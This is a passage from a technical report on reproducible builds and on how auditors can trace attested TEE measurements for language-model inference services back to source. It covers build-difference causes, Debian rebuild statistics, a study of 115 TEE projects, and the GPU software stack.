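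To find the cause, Bob needs both files, which he can compare with diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project that unpacks nested archives and turns binary formats into readable text. Here it would show Alice's date beside Bob's. Lamb and Zacchiroli find that diffoscope usually indicates what kind of fix a build needs, although an engineer still has to decide where to make it. It isn't always easy to tell whether a difference matters. GNU's *Reproducible Builds*, part of the manual for the GNU Mes compiler tools, describes an investigator who finds just a timestamp or a user's name and can conclude only that the difference is "probably harmless".

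The best fix is to delete the date, which is of little use to users because anyone can compile old source today. If the date has to stay, Alice and Bob can set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable that holds a time in seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support it use that time instead of the clock. If the programmer last changed the source on 1 September 2026, the value is 1788220800, and both binaries contain `Sep  1 2026`.

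The binaries now match, but if Alice and Bob pack them into tar archives, the archives still differ because tar records when each file last changed. They have to tell tar to replace any later times with the agreed one. In real packages, fixing one difference often reveals another.

### Other causes and their remedies

Timestamps are by far the most common cause of differences between builds, according to Lamb and Zacchiroli. Levsen's (2026) slides for a talk to Debian developers, *reproduce.debian.net*, list timestamps six times among the common causes, followed by build paths and "all the rest".

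Compilers often write the full path of a source file into error messages and debugging information. A program compiled in /home/lamby/tmp then differs from the same program compiled in /home/zack/tmp. The Reproducible Builds project worked with the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, to add options that replace the start of each path. Publishers can also make the path part of the build environment by telling everyone to build in the same directory.

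File order causes errors that are harder to notice. An operating system may list the files in a directory in any order, so a build that processes them in that order can produce different output on different machines. The Python library PikePDF linked its source files in the order they were listed. Sorting the list fixes this. Some filesystems return the same order most of the time, so a developer can repeat a build many times without seeing the problem. The Reproducible Builds project therefore wrote disorderfs, a filesystem that can deliberately change the order.

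Archives record each file's owner and modification time. Two otherwise identical archives have different hashes if one lists lamby as the owner and the other lists zack. The person who builds the archive can avoid this difference by setting the owner to a fixed number. Container images consist of such archives, so this metadata affects an image's digest.

Some build steps can produce different output on each run, even in a fixed environment. A program may loop over a table whose entries have no defined order, or write the results of parallel tasks in the order they finish. Sorting the results fixes both problems. The build also needs to replace random values, such as identifiers, with fixed values or values derived from the content. For example, the standard tool for preparing a dm-verity disk chooses a random salt by default and mixes it into every hash. Two people who prepare identical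 disks then get different root hashes, and so different launch measurements, unless the publisher fixes the salt.

Identifiers can also differ between builds after the difference that caused the mismatch has been removed. The linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into a program, can store a hash of its output called a build ID. If two builds differ only in debugging information and a later step removes that information, the build IDs still differ. Debian (2026) warns that in such cases the cause doesn't appear in the comparison log and is probably visible only in separate debugging packages.

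Uninitialised memory gets into files when a program reserves memory, fills only part of it and saves all of it. The unfilled part contains whatever was there before. GNU mtools, which creates FAT disk images, did this with its directory entries. A one-line patch now sets the memory to zero first.

Unpinned dependencies can change a build's inputs. If the instructions tell the builder to install the latest version of a library, two builds a week apart may use different code. A lock file, which lists each dependency with its version and hash, prevents this.

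An outsider can't exactly reproduce a binary that contains a digital signature, because making the signature requires the publisher's private key. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest distributing signatures as separate files, but this would require extensive changes to how software reaches users. The Linux kernel has a related problem, because its build can sign add-on modules and by default generates a new key each time. Operators who want a reproducible kernel have to switch off module signing or supply a permanent key and keep it safe.

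Generating secrets during a build makes builds differ and is also a security fault. Testers found that GBrowse, a program for viewing genomes, generated a secret login value at build time, so everyone who installed the package shared the same value. The developers moved the step to installation.

### Controlling the environment

When Debian compiles a package, it records the build environment in a .buildinfo file so that others can recreate it. The file lists the source version, the versions of the packages the build used and the hashes of the results. A rebuilder installs the same versions, repeats the build and compares the hashes.

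The package manager Nix describes each build in a file that identifies every input by hash, then runs the build in a sandbox that contains only those inputs and has no network access. A step that downloads a file may use the network, but its author has to state the expected hash in advance. Nix also gives all output files the same modification time. The name of each result normally includes a hash of its inputs, so two people with the same inputs get results with the same name. The contents can still differ if a step is random. Nix can repeat a build and report whether the bytes match.

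GNU Guix follows the same model. Its users can return to an older version of the whole package collection, including the compilers, and can run a command that compares locally built packages with those on download servers.

Bazel, a build tool that Google released, applies the idea to individual steps. Programmers declare which files each compilation reads, and Bazel can run the step in a sandbox where undeclared files are missing. But by default it uses whatever C compiler it finds on the machine, so a build is hermetic only if the project declares the compiler too.

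StageX distributes compilers, libraries and other tools as container images. The recipe for each image begins with an empty image and copies in other StageX images, identified by digest. More than one maintainer rebuilds each image and signs the result. Companies that already deploy their serving engines as containers can use these images without adopting a new package manager.

Lamb and Zacchiroli object that strict build environments slow down builds and limit developers' choice of tools, and that most can't remove randomness from a build. They prefer to fix the tools so that the environment no longer matters. Rebuilders must also find every part of a strict environment again, perhaps years later. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a distributor of open-source Android apps, had previously confirmed as reproducible (summarised in Reproducible Builds,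 2026). Only 83% still built, and missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of those that did build, 94% still matched bit for bit. Recording a dependency's hash doesn't preserve the file, so an auditor who expects to examine old releases needs an archive of everything that went into them.

### From Bitcoin to Debian

GNU developers were working on repeatable builds in the early 1990s, but the present movement began with Bitcoin. Its developers feared being blamed if someone distributed a program with a backdoor that stole users' money, according to FOSDEM's *a tale of several distros joining forces for a common goal* (2025). They built a tool called Gitian that let several people produce the same binary. The developers of Tor Browser, which hides its users' location, followed in 2013, the year Edward Snowden made his disclosures about surveillance. That year the Debian developer Jérémy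 Bobbio, known as Lunar, organised a session on applying the method to a whole operating system. In September, Debian's first mass rebuild found that 24% of packages were reproducible, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026).

The older of Debian's two current tests builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. The second build changes more than 30 settings, including the language, the host name and the clock, which is set 18 months ahead. By June 2026, Reproducible Builds counted 36,485 reproducible packages, or 95.4%, in "forky", the version of Debian then in development, on ordinary 64-bit PC processors (amd64). Another 3.3% built but gave different results, and 0.9% failed to build. Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites* gives a comparable figure of 96.9% for "trixie", the latest stable release.

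The newer test, which Levsen described in May 2026, rebuilds the packages that Debian distributes. It uses their .buildinfo files to recreate the original build conditions.

| Test | forky | trixie |
|---|---|---|
| Two builds under varied conditions, amd64 | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| Rebuild of distributed packages, amd64 only | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Rebuild of distributed packages, any processor | 98.3% | 91.7% |

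The second test is more relevant to an audit because it covers the files that servers install. Its result for security updates to trixie was lower, at 82.7% on amd64. Only 15 source packages caused the lower result, but operators who install patches promptly depend on these updates.

A high average also gives limited assurance about a single machine. Levsen showed a system on which 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible, and an attacker needs only one. In May 2026, Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Its software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and holds back existing packages that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can request exceptions. *bornhack.dk talk, WIP. almost there* (Levsen, 2026), the draft of a later talk, proposes a goal of zero unreproducible packages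 for the release after forky. According to the draft, Fedora, another Linux distribution, aims for 99% in version 45 but has no easy fixes for the kernel or for Secure Boot, which checks signatures at startup. Those parts matter for attested servers, whose measurements normally cover the kernel.

### What independent rebuilders add

Users who rely on other people's rebuilds have to decide whose result to trust. Lamb and Zacchiroli propose that builders in a loose group each publish the hash of their build, and that users trust the hash that more than half of them report. An attacker would have to take over about half of the group to get users to accept a malicious binary.

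Suppose that an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of taking over any one builder. A user who relies on a single builder faces that risk. With five builders and a majority rule, the attacker needs at least three. If the chances are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 860. In practice the chances are not independent. Rebuilders commonly run the same program, rebuilderd, and install the same compiler from the same archive, so one flaw could affect all of them.

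If users accept a package only when every rebuilder agrees, one honest rebuilder can stop a malicious binary, but one faulty or dishonest rebuilder can also block an urgent security update. Debian (2026) offers a package called repro-threshold, which adds a threshold for rebuilder agreement to apt, the program that installs Debian's software.

There are still few rebuilders. Levsen counted five or six for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He urged his audience to set up more and asked whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), Julien Malka and Arnout Engelen have designed Lila, a decentralised monitoring system for the NixOS distribution.

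### Thompson's compiler

Independent rebuilders can all get the same wrong answer if they use the same compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker makes a second change so that, whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it adds both changes to the result.
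3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the binary.
4. The attacker restores the original source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. Anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the installed binary gets another doctored compiler, which still adds the password to the login program. Reproducible builds don't reveal the tampering, because the doctored compiler produces the same output every time and every rebuilder gets the same hash. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

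A simpler form of the attack happened in 2015, when developers in China downloaded doctored copies of Apple's Xcode programming tools that added malicious code to the iPhone apps they compiled. Those copies did not reproduce themselves, and a rebuilder with a genuine copy would have obtained a different app. Thompson's version is harder to carry out because the compiler has to keep recognising its targets as programmers rewrite them.

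In 2005, David A. Wheeler described diverse double-compiling, a way to detect it. Let A be the suspect compiler binary, S its published source, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B1, differs from A byte for byte, because T generates different machine code. It should nevertheless behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
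3. Compare B2 with A.

If A is an honest build of S, then A and B1 are two versions of the same program, so they must give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with A produces A, and compiling S with B1 produces B2, so B2 must equal A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's changes and T does not, B2 is clean and the comparison fails. T can be slow and generate poor code, as long as it compiles S correctly and the attacker hasn't also modified it to protect A. The method requires the compiler's own build to be deterministic, since otherwise B2 could differ from an honest A. It also requires a second compiler that can handle S. C has several compilers, but some languages have only one. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC in his 2009 dissertation.

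In a bootstrappable build, developers start with a binary small enough for a person to inspect byte by byte, rather than checking an existing compiler. They use the binary to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Lamb and Zacchiroli reported in 2021 that a 6-kilobyte binary was enough to start a chain that led through TCC, a small C compiler, to GCC. In 2023 the Guix developers reduced the starting binary to 357 bytes, although they still relied on a much larger prebuilt program to run the build steps. The inspection also doesn't cover the kernel and processor that run the first step.

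### What a matching rebuild leaves open

A matching rebuild shows that the published source, compiled with the stated tools, gives the published binary. It rules out tampering on the publisher's build machines or during distribution, unless the attacker also compromised the tools or the rebuilder. It provides no evidence that the source is good. Insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure, as Levsen notes in his slides. For example, the SGLang flaw that exposed requests at NEAR AI would have been present in every matching rebuild.

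A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either the build is unreproducible or someone has tampered with it, and comparing hashes doesn't show which. Most mismatches have harmless causes, so a careful attacker's tampering could be mistaken for an ordinary mismatch. Levsen's list of common causes ends with a reminder that backdoors might be among them.

Reviewers may also read different source code from what builders compile. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library used across Linux. A maintainer had put part of the malicious code in the release archive but not in the public Git repository, where reviewers would normally look. Anyone who rebuilt the package from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Reproducible Builds (2024) describes whatsrc.org, a service created in response, which soon indexed almost 250,000 source archives. Its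 index showed that several Linux distributions used the same source for version 5.9 of zsh, a command-line program, but that this source did not match zsh's Git repository. The mismatch does not show that the source was malicious, since archives often contain generated files.

Version labels don't reliably lead reviewers to the right source. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied 2,984 Python packages and found that following version tags back to the Git repository failed for 15% of them, according to the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds. They wrote a tool that matches files by content instead. In March 2026, Lucas Nussbaum announced debaudit, a similar check for Debian that, according to Giraud, verifies the integrity and reproducibility of source packages. An auditor of an inference service likewise has to check, before the review begins, that the commit reviewers will read contains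 the same files as the archive the build uses.

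## How often attested software can be rebuilt

Debian can now reproduce more than 95% of its packages. Software for TEEs should do at least as well, because attestation provides little evidence about source code unless somebody can rebuild the binary. In a study published in September 2026, Wilde and colleagues tested 115 TEE projects and could reproduce the measurements of ten.

### From 115 projects to ten

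The researchers took their candidates from a public list of open-source projects for Intel's SGX and from the online marketplaces of Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They kept projects that run in a TEE or supply part of what runs there. They dropped marketplace products that customers can't buy without contacting the seller, projects that had not changed since January 2020, and projects that their developers had archived or declared unfit for production. An application that runs on two kinds of TEE counts as two projects, because its build may be reproducible on only one.

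A rebuild test needs source code with build instructions, and a reference value. For the reference value, the researchers accepted either a published measurement or a released binary from which they could calculate one. Only 27 projects offered both the source code with instructions and a reference value.

The researchers first compiled the latest release of each of these 27 using only the public documentation and compared its measurement with the reference value. Seven matched, including Intel's SGX software for Linux and the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts. The researchers then asked the developers of the other 20 for help. Nine teams replied, and their information led to three more matches.

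| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference value | 22 |
| Source but no reference value | 59 |
| Reference value but no source | 7 |
| Both, but the source did not compile | 2 |
| Both, but the measurements differed | 15 |
| Match with the developers' help | 3 |
| Match from public documentation alone | 7 |

Wilde and colleagues correctly summarise this as 91% of deployments not being reproducible, but a finished rebuild gave the wrong measurement in only 15 of the 105 failures. In 88 others, nothing could be compared because the project had not published both source and a reference value. Of the 27 projects that had published both, 10 (37%) matched. That rate is fairer to compare with Debian's, since Debian's rebuilders start with public source and a published binary.

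The 59 projects with source but no reference value may be easier to audit than the headline result suggests. If one of them runs as a live service, an auditor can take the measurement from the service's own attestation report and compare it with a rebuild. Users would still have no public value to show that everyone gets the same version. The researchers did not try to rebuild the 59 projects, so the number that would match is unknown.

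The 31 academic prototypes in the sample lower the overall rate only a little. One had a reference value and none was reproducible. Without them, 10 of 84 projects (12%) were reproducible. The test for whether a project was active was also lenient, and some of the code the researchers compiled dates from 2022.

### Processors and build tools

The researchers then looked for patterns among the 84 non-academic projects. Two of these did not specify a TEE.

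| Group | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 65 | 6 | 9.2% |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Intel TDX | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Built with Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Built in a ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Built from a Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| No build system specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

If the type of TEE made no difference, differences at least this large would appear about one time in ten (p = 0.099). Wilde and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't depend on the technology, but their numbers are too small to support so firm a conclusion. Among projects that published both source and a reference value, all four SEV-SNP projects matched without help, compared with 6 of the 22 SGX projects. If the ten matches had fallen at random among those 26 projects, they would have included all four SEV-SNP projects about 1.4% of the time.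 That figure should be treated with caution because the comparison was chosen after the results were known and the projects are not all independent of one another. Timing may explain the difference better than the processors do, since Microsoft and Secret Network both published fuller build instructions when they moved from SGX to newer TEEs.

The evidence on build systems is stronger (p = 0.012), but the top rate of 43% rests on three successes in seven, and one fewer success would have reduced it to 29%. The result doesn't prove that adopting Nix would make a project reproducible, since a team that chooses Nix may already care about reproducible builds. Most projects with no specified build system had also published no reference value, so they could not have counted as reproducible whatever tools they used.

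A match may also rest on binaries that nobody has examined. *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes reproducing an earlier version of Intel's SGX build, which downloaded a precompiled installer from Intel without checking its hash. Rebuilding software for MobileCoin, a payment network, required a ready-made Docker image of hundreds of megabytes, which is hard to audit. In such cases, a match shows that the binary comes from the source together with those unexamined files.

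### Why rebuilds failed

Rebuilds of three projects matched the official measurements once the developers supplied missing build details. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's software for shared applications in TEEs, compiled at the first attempt but gave the wrong measurement until the researchers used the same directory path as Microsoft's automated build system. The documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04, but the official release was built on Debian 11 with particular dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables. Marblerun's build configuration was undisclosed.

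Microsoft has since made CCF easier to rebuild. According to the CCF documentation, each official release now comes with a file that records the container image, the commit and the date of the package snapshot. A script uses this file to repeat the build, and the user then compares the result with the official package byte for byte.

Other builds can't produce matching measurements without a change in design. Two projects run the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB inside SGX, and both create a new certificate during every build. The certificate is included in the measurement, so the measurement changes each time. The developers chose this design because it makes deployment easier, but they could have supplied the certificate after a successful attestation instead, which would leave the measurement unchanged.

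Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, signs its SGX software with a secret key. Its developers confirmed that outsiders therefore can't reproduce the production version. The signature alone should not have this effect, because SGX leaves the signer out of the hash of the code, as Trail of Bits notes. Wilde and colleagues list an embedded secret as a cause, which would explain the mismatch if the secret is part of the measured data. The source code is public, but users have to trust the developers that the production version was built from it.

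Secret Network's newer product, a protected virtual machine called SecretVM, did better. The researchers reproduced its SEV-SNP measurement from the public instructions. On TDX, the launch value and one of the four run-time registers matched, but the other three registers did not. The researchers had to change the command for the measurement tool, but this is unlikely to have caused the mismatch because they used the same command on the released files and on their own. The developers did not reply to questions about TDX.

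Many inputs affect these registers. The tool described in Secret Network's *Full Verification* needs the firmware, the kernel and its command line, two file systems, the container deployment file, the memory size and the number of processors. The same page lets users download the released files instead of building them. Users who do this can confirm that the machine runs Secret Network's files, but not that the files came from the published source.

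Some projects had become harder to rebuild over time. Two TEE projects no longer compiled because a dependency had disappeared, as with many of the F-Droid apps. The researchers repaired the build of a third, Ternoa, by hand but got the wrong measurement. Its developers said they no longer knew all the dependencies the original build had used.

The cause of the other eleven failures is unknown because nobody replied. The researchers investigated two of them. MobileCoin's build gave the same result whatever the time, path or file system, but its measurement differed from the official one. The build result for Mystikos, which runs Linux programs in SGX, depended on both the path and the file system. The researchers rebuilt it using the original path, which they recovered from the published binary, but it still didn't match.

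Wilde and colleagues conclude that better documentation would solve most of the problems. This is true of CCF, Gramine and Marblerun, but it is harder to accept in general because 11 of the 17 remaining failures have no known cause and three of the other six involve missing or forgotten dependencies.

### Why developers rarely make it a priority

The researchers also emailed 62 contributors to SGX projects and interviewed 12 of them, one in writing. Half worked in academia and half in industry. Eight said reproducibility had little or no priority in their projects. Only one described it as a priority, and that participant's organisation doesn't release a build that can't be reproduced.

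Seven of the 12 participants used "reproducible" to mean that others could repeat published results, as in science, while three described building the same binary from the same source. Four participants said that they or others did not know why reproducible builds matter for SGX, or showed misconceptions about them.

Six participants said they lacked control over the build environment, which was the most common complaint. In a large company, another team often runs the automated system that compiles the code, and much of what goes into a build comes from outside suppliers. Four participants blamed the complexity of TEE software. One of them thought protected virtual machines contain too much software for reproducibility to be feasible, though the four SEV-SNP matches are evidence against this.

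The work takes time. One participant's company assigned an employee to the problem for five to six weeks, and the participant expected to keep investing much effort. Another estimated that the work had taken 5% to 10% of the development budget over the years. Customers may not reward that effort. The participant whose organisation treats reproducibility as a selling feature said customers think it important until they learn what verification involves, and then settle for "a checkbox". A different participant said companies know about the problem but don't want to spend staff time on it.

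One participant warned that outsiders can reproduce an urgent fix only if the developers publish its source, which can show attackers the flaw before all users have updated. An inference service faces the same problem if it promises that every running version matches public code.

These accounts come from a small group who agreed to talk, and all of them had worked mainly with SGX. The reasons they give for the failures are plausible, but we can't tell from these accounts how common each reason is.

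### What the results mean for inference stacks

None of the 27 projects that the researchers tried to rebuild is a language model service. They include blockchains, databases, key managers and tools for writing TEE software. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found few AI projects in the wider field as well. Of 241 open-source projects that use SGX or TrustZone, an Arm technology for phones and small devices, it classed 28 (12%) as protecting AI models. The survey leaves out SEV-SNP and TDX, so it misses most services that run large models in protected virtual machines.

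The 37% success rate is therefore a poor forecast for inference services, and could be too high or too low. An SGX project may need to reproduce only one program, whereas an inference service in a protected virtual machine needs a reproducible operating system, GPU drivers and serving engine. But the few projects that used virtual machines on AMD processors did well. The closest of these to an inference stack is SecretVM, whose disk image includes Nvidia's GPU drivers, according to Secret Network's *Architecture*. Its SEV-SNP match suggests that the lower layers of an inference stack can be reproducible, but it isn't evidence about a serving engine running on top.

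The results justify scepticism when an operator treats attestation and open source code as sufficient. An auditor should ask for the reference value and the exact build environment, then try a rebuild before relying on either. A successful rebuild does not establish the quality of the code. Niu and colleagues found insecure practices, such as hard-coded passwords or keys, in 61 of the 241 projects they studied.

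*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential safety audits, accepts that outsiders can't rebuild the processor's microcode and security firmware, because the chip makers keep the source private. It argues that the risk is limited because every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one customer. A flaw or backdoor in that firmware would still affect everyone.

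Meta is working on the layers above for its Private Processing system. Lilly (2026), in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, describes a first attempt at a reproducible kernel for that system. He built the kernel twice and compared the hashes of about 4,800 compiled pieces to find the parts that needed fixing. He set the recorded time, user name and host name to constant values, and switched off features that change with every build, including the signing of add-on modules. In the end, every piece matched between builds, as did the finished kernel. However, Lilly used the standard Linux source and an ordinary Meta development server. He presents extending the method to the production kernel, which contains Meta's own changes, as the next step.

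## Rebuilding the software that serves large language models

Lilly's kernel is only one layer of an inference stack, and several of the layers above it are harder to rebuild. For example, an operator might run vLLM in a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 attached. vLLM is mostly Python code. It uses PyTorch, an open-source neural network library, for the arithmetic, and PyTorch uses CUDA, Nvidia's compilers and libraries for programming its GPUs. Below these are the GPU driver, the Linux kernel and the virtual firmware, which starts the virtual machine. SGLang relies on the same layers.

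To trace the machine's measurement back to source code, an auditor must account for every layer. The table below gives each layer's status as of October 2026. "Claimed" means the publisher describes the build as repeatable, "shown" means outsiders or independent developers have reported a match, and "unknown" means no published test is known.

| Layer | Is the source public? | Bit-for-bit rebuild | Main obstacle |
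|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Yes on AWS (SEV-SNP) and Azure, no on Google Cloud | Claimed for AWS, unavailable for Azure and Google Cloud | Cloud companies' internal build tools |
| Kernel and operating system | Yes | Shown for SecretVM on AMD processors, claimed for several others | Signing keys, package versions that disappear |
| GPU driver: kernel modules | Yes | Unknown | Signing keys, compilation on each machine |
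| GPU driver: other parts, and GPU firmware | No | Impossible for outsiders | Nvidia publishes only binaries |
| CUDA compilers and libraries | Mostly no | Impossible for the closed parts | Nvidia publishes only binaries |
| PyTorch | Yes | Shown for a 2021 version without CUDA, unknown with CUDA | Build time, bundled libraries, a closed compiler |
| Other Python packages | Usually | Varies by package | Prebuilt files with bundled libraries |
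| Serving engine | Yes, though some images add unreleased patches | Not shown for vLLM's compiled parts, unknown for SGLang | Variable data from Nvidia's compiler |
| Container image | The recipe usually is | Unknown for the official vLLM and SGLang images | Logs, caches, unpinned versions |
| GPU code generated after launch | Some of the compilers are open | Outside any rebuild of the image | The code depends on the GPU and the settings |

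### Virtual firmware

Clouds commonly base this firmware on OVMF, open-source code from the edk2 project. AWS publishes its changes to edk2 for virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP and builds the firmware with Nix. Anyone with Nix installed can repeat the build with one command and compare the result with the released file. A second tool calculates the launch measurement from the firmware and the number of virtual processors, which it needs because the measurement also covers each processor's starting state. VPSBG, a smaller hosting company, publishes similar instructions for the firmware of its measured-boot service, but not for that of its other servers.

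Google Cloud publishes its firmware only as a binary and signs the measurement. A customer can check that a machine runs the binary Google meant to deploy but can't trace that binary to source. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google keeps the source private and compiles its own version of OVMF with internal tools, and that even the public edk2 code doesn't build deterministically. AWS's instructions suggest that a fixed build environment can solve the latter problem, so the main obstacle at Google is the private source and tools.

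On Azure, the TDX launch value covers Microsoft software called OpenHCL. Microsoft has published the source, but its production builds are not reproducible, according to Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility*, part of a guide to confidential computing. The guide grades each layer from R0 (no source) to R4 (anyone can rebuild it). It puts most cloud firmware at R0, OpenHCL at R1 and AWS's firmware at R4. It advises operators to accept R0 or R1 only if they have decided to trust the cloud company and documented that decision. This is sensible advice for a company protecting its own data, but an inference service makes promises to other people, who need to know that the operator has decided to trust the cloud company on their behalf.

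Operators with their own servers can choose the firmware. Tinfoil, for example, pins one version of OVMF. But they have to find a version with the right patches. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* warns that the standard packages for an Ubuntu 24.04 host lack part of what SEV-SNP and TDX need. The operator has to compile AMD's versions from source for SEV-SNP or use a special build from Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, for TDX. Ubuntu 25.04 added host support for SEV-SNP, and 25.10 added it for TDX.

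### Kernel and operating system

Several projects assemble the whole guest system with mkosi, a tool that installs a Linux distribution's packages into a disk image. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, uses it for images that run in TEEs. According to its post *Building Trust Through Reproducibility*, the same inputs always give bit-for-bit identical images, and mkosi writes a list of every Debian package in the result. An auditor can look up each listed package in Debian's public rebuild results.

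COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* describes a similar system for the machines of a confidential computing network. The TDX launch value covers the firmware, RTMR1 covers the kernel, and RTMR2 covers the startup files and kernel command line. If only RTMR2 differs, a rebuilder can tell that the kernel matches and the problem is in the startup files or the command line.

Tinfoil builds its image from Ubuntu packages with a stripped-down kernel, and says the result is byte-for-byte reproducible. Ubuntu's case study of Tinfoil attributes this partly to Ubuntu's snapshot service, which archives past package versions. According to *Verifying TEE Applications*, dstack's operating system is reproducible, but dstack's developers found reproducible builds too complex for their other components and compile those inside a TEE instead.

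These are all publishers' claims about their own images, whereas outsiders obtained the SecretVM match on AMD processors.

### Nvidia's driver, firmware and CUDA

Nvidia has published the source code for the kernel modules in its Linux driver. The driver's user-space components, including the library libcuda.so, and the firmware it loads onto the GPU are available only as binaries.

Even the open modules are awkward to rebuild. Many Linux systems compile them on each machine after installation, so the publisher has no finished file to measure in advance. Project Resistor's *Pre-built NVIDIA Open Kernel Modules* offers modules that the project has compiled and signed with a key held in an AWS service. Outsiders would have to remove the signatures before comparing the modules with a rebuild. Project Resistor expects Nova, a new driver that is part of the kernel, to make these modules unnecessary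 later in 2026. Auditors could then rebuild the driver with the kernel, but Nova still relies on Nvidia's binary firmware.

Operators usually take Nvidia's packages and pin them to an exact version. Cohere, which develops language models, does this with four driver packages from Nvidia's repository. When its engineers added an option to move from the 580 series to version 595.71.05, they noted that the new driver would change the RTMR2 measurement. Anyone who checks that measurement would need a second set of expected values before Cohere could switch its production machines.

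The CUDA libraries are mostly closed too. The maintainers of CUDA packages for Nix mark nearly all of them as binary code with a restrictive licence. One maintainer explains in a NixOS forum post, *RE: “What does CUDA team do (now)?”*, that these labels mean fundamentally weaker guarantees of reproducibility and security than the rest of the package collection. A Nix build of vLLM can therefore be repeatable even though much of its GPU code comes from binaries that only Nvidia can build from source.

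The library libcuda.so raises a further problem because a build doesn't link it into the finished program. Another forum post, *On nixpkgs and the "AI" (follow-up to 2023 Nix Developer Dialogues)*, explains that the library belongs to the machine's driver, so programs look for it when they start. Container software normally makes the machine's copy visible inside the container, so the container image's digest doesn't cover it. An auditor has to find the library on the virtual machine's system disk and check that the measurement covers that disk.

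How much this matters depends on whether the auditor is worried about the operator or about Nvidia. If an operator alters one of Nvidia's files, its hash changes, so a verifier who has the original's hash will notice. That check won't catch a fault or backdoor in the original. Users already trust Nvidia to build the GPU and protect its signing key, but closed libraries also require them to trust a large body of software. That software works close to private data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the programs on an H100 start from a CPU process that also handles the plaintext prompts and the model's weights.

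### PyTorch and prebuilt Python packages

Most operators install PyTorch as a wheel, an archive of Python code and libraries that the publisher has already compiled. A wheel has to work on many Linux systems, so its publisher often includes copies of other projects' libraries. A wheel with GPU support also includes Nvidia's closed libraries or installs them as separate wheels. An auditor who compares the wheel with PyTorch's source therefore has to identify each extra library and find out where it came from. *No Snake Oil* reports a low match rate for Python packages, which gives little reason to expect a rebuilt wheel to be identical to the published one.

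Building PyTorch from source avoids the bundled files but brings in code that the build downloads from other projects' repositories. In 2021, Guix developers found that repeated builds of PyTorch 1.9.0 differed. They traced the difference to NNPACK, a library of fast routines for CPUs, whose build appears to number some names in the order that parallel tasks finish. In *python-pytorch is not reproducible*, zimoun (2021) confirmed that once Guix built NNPACK as a separate package, PyTorch builds matched but NNPACK builds still didn't. zimoun also noticed that the PyTorch build kept downloading its own copies of libraries that it no longer used. Guix excludes closed software, so this result doesn't cover PyTorch with CUDA.

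Debian compiles PyTorch 2.6.0 with options that hide the build path and warn about compilation dates, according to a log it published in September 2025. These options address two common causes of differences between builds but don't establish that two builds match. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* records a test of an older version, 1.7.1, on 32-bit ARM processors. The test ran out of time in February 2024, so it doesn't show whether that version builds reproducibly.

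Compile time is a serious obstacle to rebuilding PyTorch. In the forum thread *How to properly setup an environment with Pytorch?*, a Nix user reported that their machine had compiled for hours and never finished. CUDA accepts only certain versions of the ordinary C++ compiler, and according to *Properly dealing with ML / CUDA / Python*, the wrong version can crash a build after several hours at full load. *python313Packages.torch-bin Build Failue* reports that building flash-attn, an add-on that speeds up part of a language model's arithmetic, used up 96 gigabytes of memory and swap space in five seconds when one user didn't limit the number of parallel jobs.

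These complaints come from people with ordinary computers, and a company with large build servers would have less trouble. But the people best placed to check an operator's claims independently may be volunteers or small audit firms. A rebuild test needs at least one full build per release, and a second if the first doesn't match and the auditor wants to know whether the build is deterministic.

### Attempts to rebuild a serving engine

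In *Running the Latest vLLM on the NVIDIA DGX Spark*, one of the few public tests of a vLLM image, technology blogger Techno Tim describes building his own image for Nvidia's small desktop AI computer because the official one was more than a month behind. He pinned the base image by digest, the source code of vLLM and two libraries by commit, and PyTorch by version number. One of those libraries is NCCL, which lets GPUs exchange data. He compiled it himself because Nvidia's ready-made package can include the time it was built.

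An automated job then builds the image twice in a row on the same machine and compares five items:

1. the hash of NCCL without its debugging information
2. the hash of the parts of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, that need no compilation
3. a file of build details, including every pinned version
4. a list of the installed Python packages
5. a list of the installed Ubuntu packages

If any of these differ, the job fails. It also compares the compiled vLLM and FlashInfer packages, but doesn't fail if they differ. Techno Tim explains that nvcc, Nvidia's compiler, can still write data that varies between builds into the debugging sections of the CPU code.

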